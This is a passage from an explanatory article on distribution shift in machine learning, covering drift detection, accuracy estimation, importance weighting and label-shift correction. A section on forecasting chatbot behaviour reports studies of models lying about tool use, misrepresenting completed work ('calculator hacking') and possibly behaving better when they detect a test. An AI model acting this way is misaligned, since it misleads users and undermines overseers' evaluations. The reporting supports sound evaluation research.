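|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
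| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift themselves, by changing the mix of ages within California. The two shifts that come mostly from changed inputs have the highest R², as one would expect if the right answers stay the same. But R² doesn't always fall as the share of changed answers rises. The taxi data have the largest share and only a middling R².

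A low R² means that accuracy on the original test is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Better scores on the original test can even go along with worse results on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on the tumour slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they also trained versions that had to rely on different features.

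Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the inverse relationship because of the models those studies compared. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes over the data, the relationship disappeared. They found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

Shortcuts can explain these results. If most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water, a model that relies on the background scores higher on similar pictures and lower on birds photographed elsewhere. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues, the training set that gave the best held-out score gave the worst score on X-rays from Indiana.

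*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels can also reverse the relationship. A flexible model can memorise a mislabelled example by giving small weights to features that have nothing to do with the answer. On data similar to the training data, these weights do little harm because their effects mostly cancel, but a shift can make them add up. Suppose a linear model classifies a case as positive with a score of +2, and has 100 irrelevant features with a weight of 0.1 each. If a shift moves each of those features by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3 and the answer flips. With only 20 such features, the score would fall by 0.6 and the answer would stay the same.

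More training data can therefore reduce accuracy under shift. In the researchers' simulations with wrong labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one. The larger set contained more mislabelled examples, and the model used more irrelevant features to memorise them.

They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after introducing a correlation between region and label and corrupting each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised the corrupted training set, higher accuracy on the original distribution went with lower accuracy on new images. The relationship was positive without the corrupted labels, and weakly positive among networks that hadn't fully memorised them. Few real datasets have so many wrong labels, so the experiment shows that the reversal is possible with real images, but not that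 it is common.

### Models with equal test scores

The models' results on the tumour slides varied widely, even though their held-out accuracy was nearly the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data.

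A model with two features is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and x₁ equals x₂ in every training example. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions, and no held-out test can distinguish them. For a collapsed lung, x₁ might be the visible edge of the lung and x₂ the chest tube. In untreated patients, the model with weights (1, 0) works as before, while the one with weights (0, 1) misses every case. Which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers that start the training.

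Underspecification differs from the waterbird problem, in which a model has to use the shortcut to get the best held-out score, so developers must accept a lower score to get a better model. With underspecification, a good model can score as well as a bad one, so developers can look for it without accepting a lower score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that a held-out test doesn't cover. A stress test may score each subgroup separately, use data from another source, or change a detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output. Models with equal held-out scores gave different results on these tests in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

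Underspecification doesn't explain all of the variation on the tumour slides. When Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, large differences between types remained.

### Models that get older

A model can also lose accuracy in a setting where it already works, because the world changes. The widely repeated claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

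The datasets covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the next-day prices of 11 shares. The researchers simulated thousands of deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date, up to several years later for the longest datasets. They then calculated

relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

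A model whose squared error doubles under shift has lost substantial accuracy. If it explained 80% of the variation in waiting times before the shift, it explains 60% afterward, provided the waiting times still vary as much.

The 91% is the share of combinations in which error grew. It doesn't measure the size of the increase, so it doesn't mean that 91% of models in use become unreliable. The combinations come from only four fields, and all the models predict a number, so the study included no image classifiers or language models. Nobody retrained the models as they aged, whereas many companies retrain theirs regularly.

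Some of the increase could also come from harder test periods. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples.

Vela and colleagues found that errors grew slowly in some cases, hardly grew in years in others, and sometimes jumped after a long period of good results. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew.

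A fixed model has a fixed expected loss on a fixed distribution, so a lasting rise in loss must come from some change in the data, even one too subtle to see on a chart. The researchers conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain, which is true only in the sense that the same drift harms some models and not others.

Gradual drift is easier to plan for than sudden drift. Before release, developers can train on older records and test on newer ones, as Vela and colleagues did, to see how fast the error grows. But they can't use past records to measure the effect of an event that hasn't happened yet. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* gives new marketing campaigns, natural disasters and expansion into new markets as examples. Sudden drift can also cause more errors over the same period. If the error rate rises by half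 a point a month, it is 6 points higher after a year, but the average increase over that year is only 3 points. If it jumps by 6 points after the first month, the average increase is 5.5 points.

Language models become outdated because their weights store facts from text written before training ended. When a country gets a new president, the right answer to "Who is the president?" changes, which is concept drift. Questions about products or events that didn't exist when training ended are new inputs.

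The average loss of accuracy may look small. Suppose a fifth of users' questions depend on facts that can change, and 10% of those facts change each year. After two years, 19% of them are out of date, which affects about 4% of all questions. But a model that relies on what it learned in training is almost always wrong on those questions. An old test set would not reveal the problem, because its answer key is as old as the model's knowledge. A chatbot with web search can find newer facts, if it runs a search when a question needs one.

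### Whether varied pretraining has closed the gaps

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that pretraining models on ImageNet, a large general image collection, before adapting them to a task raised accuracy on both the original and the new data. On the satellite images, the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others, so they did better in use only as much as expected from their test scores. On the animal photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with an unfamiliar camera in a forest but not with satellite images, all taken from above.

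Larger training sets have since closed much of the gap for everyday photographs, as the 2026 scores on the ImageNet replication and ObjectNet show. This is partly because these two tests are no longer far from the training data. Models still perform poorly on places that the web covers poorly, for example when identifying where a picture was taken.

Varied training data helps less when the correct answers for the same inputs change, as they often do in tabular data, because more records from the original population can't correct for that. To learn how income depends on occupation in Puerto Rico, a model trained on Californian census records needs either Puerto Rican records or the missing features that explain the difference.

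## Detecting shift and estimating the loss after deployment

Once a model is in use, its developers can see the real inputs and the model's predictions immediately. The right answers often arrive weeks later or never, so most monitoring uses only inputs and predictions to estimate whether the model has got worse.

### Where the gap opens

Rule 37 in Zinkevich's guide divides the gap between training and live performance into steps, because a drop at each step has a different likely cause. Suppose a model that predicts app installs has these invented AUCs:

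| Data | AUC | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.86 | |
| Held-out examples from the same weeks | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Examples from the next day, with features from the batch job | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| The same next-day requests, as the live system handled them | 0.75 | 0.07 |

A drop in performance from training to held-out data is normal, because a model fits its own examples a little too well. A large drop suggests it has memorised them. A large drop from held-out to next-day data suggests that some features go out of date quickly. There should be no drop from next-day to live data, because the same model should give the same output for the same example wherever it runs. Any difference probably comes from an engineering error, so the team should check its serving code before retraining the model. This check doesn't need labels, since engineers can run saved requests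 through both the training and serving code and compare the outputs.

To get the next-day figure, a team tests the model on data later than all its training data, following Zinkevich's rule 33. If the training data end on January 5, the team tests on data from January 6 onwards. A random held-out split is an easier test because the model has trained on other records from the same days. For example, an app that was briefly popular on January 3 appears in both the training and test data. Zinkevich expects a model to do slightly, but not radically, worse on the later data. The average install rate may change from day to day, so AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the examples, is a better measure to compare. Zinkevich also recommends choosing the model's settings by their next-day results.

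Small gaps at every step don't rule out a sustained loss, because none of these figures covers items that the system never showed.

### Alarms on the inputs

Data faults often do harm without being noticed. Google Play once relied on a table that had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. In another of Zinkevich's examples, the share of records with a value for a feature suddenly drops from 90% to 60%. A team can catch such changes by comparing each feature's recent values with those from a reference period and alerting when they differ too much.

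It is hard to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. A statistical test measures whether chance alone could explain the difference, which is the wrong criterion for very large datasets because even negligible differences can be significant. Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues showed this in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* with the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts. They replaced 10,000 of 100 million data points, or 0.01%, and the test raised an alarm in 7 of 10 trials. With 100 million records in each period, two shares of about 30% typically differ by chance by only 0.0065 percentage points. A rise from 30% to 30.02% is therefore statistically significant, although it would harm hardly any model.

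They chose a simpler measure, the largest change in the share of any single value:

distance = the largest value of |P(v) − Q(v)| over all values v

Suppose card payments fall from 60% of an online shop's orders to 56%, bank transfers rise from 30% to 31% and vouchers rise from 10% to 13%. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.04. A team that has set its threshold at 0.05 gets no alarm, and the result would be the same with a thousand times as many orders in the same proportions. Engineers can understand the threshold without knowing any statistics.

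The measure can miss large changes when a feature has many rare values. If a shop sells 1,000 products that each make up 0.1% of orders, and replaces all of them with new ones, the distance is only 0.001. Checking orders against a list of valid product codes would catch this change.

Testing many features also causes false alarms. A team that tests 200 features every day at the usual 5% significance level will get about ten alarms a day even when nothing has changed, and its engineers will soon stop reading them.

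Developers detect shift in images by comparing numbers that a model computes from each image, since images have no columns to compare as tables do. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tried many tests on image datasets in *Failing Loudly* (2019). Their best overall method passed the images through an already trained classifier and ran statistical tests on its outputs. Training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones was also useful, mainly for seeing what had changed and whether the change was likely to be harmful.

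No single test for distribution shift works best everywhere. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on others. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. The researchers then applied several tests to groups of 16, 32 and 64 new images. Larger groups generally made the shift easier to detect. One test was reliable even with 16 images, while another detected few shifts until the groups were larger. Results also depended on the model and the new collection. The reported detection rates count only groups that had shifted, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

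Collecting 64 images may take too long for a drone in flight. Methods that judge one image at a time avoid this delay, but in the same study they had AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 for distinguishing new images from familiar ones. A system that reacted to every image they flagged would often react to familiar ones.

### Why an alarm is not a measure of harm

Even a perfect detector would show only that the inputs have changed. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compares input changes with actual losses for PathGen-CLIP, a model that decides whether a tissue image shows a tumour by comparing it with short written descriptions. The images came from the same five hospitals as the tumour slides in WILDS. Three hospitals that share a type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two, each with a different scanner, served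 as new sites.

The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured how far each batch was from the reference images. They divided the result by the distance that batches from the reference hospitals typically show:

| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, by two common distances | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Input shift, by Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
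| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every input measure would have raised an alarm at both hospitals. But the model lost a lot of accuracy at only one of them, and that hospital had the smaller shift by the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. Images from the other, the fifth hospital, differed in ways that didn't affect how the model separated tumours from healthy tissue.

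The last row is the researchers' own indicator. If p is the probability of a tumour that the model gives for an image, then

confidence = 2 × the average of |p − 0.5|

An image with p = 0.8 contributes 0.6 to the indicator, and one with p = 0.47 contributes 0.06. At the fourth hospital, many of the probabilities moved towards 0.5, and the indicator fell in all 20 batches. It rose at the fifth. This is promising, but the 20 batches from a hospital share its scanner and staining, so the result amounts to two observations. Half of the images in every batch contained tumours, so the experiment also doesn't show how the indicator would change if tumours became rarer.

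Concept shift can also make a model worse without setting off an alarm. If apartment prices rise while the inputs stay the same, for example, the model's predictions stay the same too, so neither a check on the inputs nor a confidence indicator detects the shift.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Some methods estimate the model's accuracy instead of only signalling a shift. The simplest uses the average probability that a classifier assigns to its predicted classes. A classifier is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right on 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90%. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. But many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs, so the estimate is often too high.

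Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, a method that doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs. The developers find the confidence threshold, say 0.7, that the model exceeds on exactly 900 of the 1,000. They then run the model on 1,000 unlabelled photographs from real use. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 780 of them, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method relies on the share of photographs above the threshold still matching the share of right answers, but those particular 780 answers need not all be right.

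In tests on several image benchmarks and on WILDS, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts included artificially corrupted images, replicated test sets and new subgroups of familiar classes. In most of these shifts, the right answer for a given image stays the same, so the results are weaker evidence that the method works on tabular data, where most large drops in performance occur because the right answer for a given input has changed.

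The method fails when a model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. An X-ray model that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it may predict with high confidence that an untreated patient is healthy. If many untreated patients arrive, the model's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls, so the estimate misses the drop.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

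Other methods take old cases whose right answers are known and adjust them to resemble the new ones. The adjustment has to match what really changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If the recorded listening counts fall, people may be listening less, and more of them will probably leave. Or a lookup may have failed and the software may have filled in zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The input data can look the same in both cases.

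Importance weighting gives more weight to old subscribers who resemble the current ones. It assumes that P(y | x) has not changed and that the old data include every kind of current subscriber. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones so that the total difference in their features is as small as possible, then gives each new record the answer from its paired old record. It assumes that the recorded features have changed but the people and their answers have not.

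The researchers simulated both kinds of change and estimated the model's F1 score. The table gives the average error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Assume no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed lookup set half of the listening records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

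Each method worked when its assumption was true, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Importance weighting failed after the broken lookup because it gave extra weight to old subscribers who really had stopped listening, and those people were much more likely to leave.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the missing data and the change in population separately. They start with old records whose answers are known. If the live system now lacks the age of 60% of subscribers, they delete 60% of the ages from the old records and fill the gaps as the live software does. They then reweight the old records to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known answers.

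For the subscriber data with missing values, the combined method's accuracy estimates had an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no loss of accuracy. The combined method also had the smallest average error across twelve other datasets, at 1.7 points. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change in the F1 score was slightly more accurate.

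The team can estimate the benefit of a repair by running the same procedure twice, once with all the current faults and once with one of them removed. In a simulated twelve-week example, the most conspicuous fault in week 6 was a customer profile lookup that failed for many subscribers, but fixing it would have gained little. A change in how the software recorded payment types mattered more.

All the faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that the engineers had correctly identified each one. The errors grew when some faults went unidentified. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of the example, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The labels that would have revealed the fall take 37 days to arrive.

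No label-free method can work for every shift. For example, the flats for sale in two cities could have exactly the same features, while prices follow the old pattern in one city and have doubled in the other. A model would make identical predictions in both, so a method that uses only inputs and predictions would give both the same estimated accuracy, and at least one estimate would be wrong. A team that relies on such an estimate needs some other reason, such as knowledge of the market, to believe that the relationship between features and prices hasn't changed.

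### Labelling a sample of real cases

The direct way to measure accuracy is to take a random sample of live cases, find the right answers and count the model's errors. This works under any kind of shift, as long as the labels are right. If n is the number of labelled cases and a is the accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[a × (1 − a) / n]

| Labelled cases | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
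|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.8 points |

The sample size needed hardly depends on total traffic, so 10,000 cases are enough whether a service handles a million requests a day or a billion. But a group that makes up 1% of the traffic supplies only about 100 of those cases. The model's accuracy on that group could fall from 90% to 85%, and the team couldn't tell the drop from chance.

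The team can fix this by sampling the small group more heavily. If it labels 1,000 cases from the group and 9,000 from everyone else, the group's margin at 90% accuracy shrinks from ±5.9 points to ±1.9. To calculate overall accuracy, the team weights the group's result at its actual share of 1%, and the overall margin stays at about ±0.6. Heavier sampling helps only with groups the team has thought of.

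Small changes are hard to detect even with large samples. If the team labels 10,000 cases each month and accuracy is about 90%, the difference between two months has a margin of error of ±0.8 points. Such noise is one reason Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults in Claude's serving software. Comparing two versions of a model on the same cases removes some of the noise, because easy and hard cases then affect both versions equally.

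Labelling also takes time. At a minute each, 10,000 cases take 167 hours, and many can't be labelled right away. A bank may not know for months whether a borrower will repay, and some fraud is discovered only when a customer complains. During that delay, a team has only alarms and estimates. One sensible approach is to use these for early warning and check their reliability against the labelled sample.

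### Forecasting how a language model will behave

Ten thousand conversations are too few to measure some rare kinds of chatbot misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in a particular way in 35 of every 100,000 answers, a sample of that size contains only three or four examples. Developers also want to know these rates before they release a model, when it has no live traffic to sample.

Tests built from past failures don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI publishes scores on difficult prompts from real use, but warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic because it chose cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for finding out whether a known weakness has improved.

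In 2025, OpenAI's researchers first described deployment simulation, a test that forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, delete the last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real answers in the same way to check the forecast.

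In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

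OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss. The simulation's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate might be 15.

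A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. Developers most want to know about those categories, but they can't tell beforehand which ones they will be.

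The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which ruled out changes in users' messages as a cause. The largest errors remained, and came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, including separate software for generating answers, the same kind of mismatch that causes feature skew. Changes in what users wrote would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the software difference.

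Another advantage of simulated conversations over traditional evaluations is that models can't easily recognise them as tests. When asked to classify conversations as real or as tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each set of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a traditional evaluation would overestimate how well it behaves in deployment, where the cues that reveal a test are missing.

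Agents that edit files and run programs are harder to simulate. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to generate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also received the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

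OpenAI has since applied the approach to newer models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting.

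The conversations are also a selected sample. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. If people use a new model in new ways, old conversations won't include those uses.

Outside researchers have no access to these logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, where such failures have few opportunities to occur.

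A random sample of practical size will usually miss very rare failures. A failure has to occur about three times per 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare failures, and they can build some of these tests from past incidents. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running agent after several incidents and built new tests from them. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in real use.

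## Reducing the loss

Once a team knows that its model does worse in deployment than in testing, and has ruled out a bug in its code, its options depend on what data it has from deployment. Tamang and colleagues sort methods for covariate shift by the data they need from the new population. Transfer learning needs labelled cases, domain adaptation needs only unlabelled inputs, and domain generalisation needs neither.

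### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a form of domain adaptation that reuses the old labelled data. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y)

where P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. The expected weighted loss in training is then

Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × L(f(x), y) = Σ Q(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

because P cancels. The right-hand side is the expected loss in use, so a model that minimises the weighted loss is aiming at the right target. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both places and also cancels, which leaves w = Q(x) / P(x). A team can estimate this ratio without any new labels by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being new, its weight is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The examination rates that correct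 for position bias in clicks work on the same principle.

The cancellation is valid only if P is above zero wherever Q is. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, therefore assume that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. Weighting could not have helped the straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1, because its training set had no inputs between 1 and 2 to weight.

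The camera company does have some overlap. Its 10,000 labelled photographs are 95% from its own cameras and 5% from other brands, while real use is half and half. The weights are 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, for its own photographs and 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, for the others. The same weights correct the held-out test. The model is wrong on 5% of the company's photographs and 30% of the others, so the weighted error rate is

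0.95 × 0.53 × 5% + 0.05 × 10 × 30% = 17.5%

which is the true error rate in use.

### What the weights cost

Half of that estimate now depends on only 500 photographs. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the camera company, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is about 1,900. This is 81% smaller than the actual sample, although the company still uses every photograph.

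The formula is only a rule of thumb because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged, as *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, explains. The camera company's heavily weighted photographs are those on which the model's errors vary most, so its weighted error rate will typically be off by 1.1 percentage points, about as much as an estimate from 1,260 random photographs. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives examples from a method for attaching error margins to predictions. The actual variance was 12% higher than the formula implied when the large weights fell on large errors, and 27% lower when they fell on small ones.

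Weighting for irrelevant inputs reduces the effective sample size much further. Suppose the share of photographs in portrait format also rises from 5% to 50%, independently of the brand, and the format does not affect the right answer. Weighting for both changes cuts the effective sample size by another 81%, to 361, with no benefit. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that adding input features cannot raise the effective sample size of the full distributions, so they recommend selecting features before weighting.

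*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by training a network to keep only the information that predicts the answer, then calculating weights from the network's output. This method had the highest average accuracy across six datasets of the four variants compared. It can backfire if the network discards something relevant, because cases with the same network output may then need different answers in training and deployment.

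Developers can also use weights to correct for sampling they do themselves. Rule 30 in Zinkevich's guide is to sample at random when there is too much data, rather than train on only the first dozen files. An example that had a 30% chance of being kept then gets a weight of 10/3. Suppose an app store's log has 1,000 clicks and 9,000 results without a click, and the team keeps all the clicks but only 30% of the rest. Clicks then make up 27% of the sample, and a model trained without weights would predict far too many. Giving each kept result without a click a weight of 10/3 brings the click rate back to 10%.

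### Weighting in large neural networks

As Shimodaira's result implies, weights matter most when a model is too simple to fit every kind of case, so that fitting some better means fitting others worse. A large neural network can often fit its whole training set. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still matter for such networks. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs.

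Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change.

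*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this theoretically. If a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, long training moves its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the extra copies don't move that boundary.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*) attributed the failure of importance weighting to the loss function instead of the size of the network. When a model classifies an example correctly by a margin z, the usual loss is roughly e⁻ᶻ. Giving the example a weight of 10 has the same effect as reducing its margin by 2.3, which hardly matters once margins are in the hundreds. If the loss is 1/z, an example with a weight of 10 needs ten times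 the margin to reach the same loss, however long training lasts. With such a loss, weighting worked again, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same kind of weighting.

Another option is to re-weight the loss and stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the rare ones. With re-weighting, it learned all four at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same solution.

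Early stopping is already common. Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually adapt BERT, a language model, with three or four passes through the new data, whereas the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions Byrd and Lipton tested took over 100 passes to settle. So weighting may well work in an ordinary project, but a team has to check this on data that resemble real use.

If a team has a small labelled sample from deployment, it can also update the weights on training examples during training. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) adjust these weights in every batch so that the weighted examples match the sample. Because the sample has labels, the method can handle changes in the answers as well as in the inputs. But it needs the same overlap, so it can't teach the model a right answer that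 never occurred with similar inputs in training.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, a team needs only one weight for each class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to find these weights from a model's predictions, without labels from use. Their method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each right answer on held-out data. For a spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and good mail, it might be:

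| | Spam | Good mail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 45% | 5% |
| Filter delivers it | 5% | 45% |

Suppose the filter now flags 26% of incoming mail instead of 50%. Under label shift, spam still looks like spam, so the filter flags the same share of it as before. Only the amounts of spam and good mail have changed, by unknown factors w(spam) and w(good):

0.45 × w(spam) + 0.05 × w(good) = 0.26

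0.05 × w(spam) + 0.45 × w(good) = 0.74

The solution is w(spam) = 0.4 and w(good) = 1.6, so spam has fallen from 50% of the mail to 20%. The team can retrain with these weights, or keep the model and multiply its odds of spam by 0.4 / 1.6. A message that the filter gave a 50% chance of being spam then has a 20% chance. Adjusting the output also avoids weights whose effect fades during training, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities. With more classes, there are more equations, but the method is the same.

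The filter can be inaccurate as long as it flags spam and good mail at different rates. Here it flags 90% of spam and 10% of good mail, a difference of 80 points, so an error of one point in the measured flagging rate shifts the estimated share of spam by 1.25 points. If it flagged 52% of spam and 48% of good mail, the same error would shift the estimate by 25 points.

The correction goes wrong when the messages themselves change. If spam makes up 30% of the mail, but spammers find new wording and the filter catches only 60% of it, the filter flags 25% of messages. The equations then give a spam share of about 19%, so the team would make the filter more lenient even though spammers had learned to evade it.

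### Training for the worst case

Weighting requires knowing something about Q. A team that doesn't know where its model will run can try to make it work for every group in the training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, for neural networks. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, rather than the average loss over all the data. For the camera company, a lower loss on its own photographs would not improve the objective while another brand's photographs had a higher loss.

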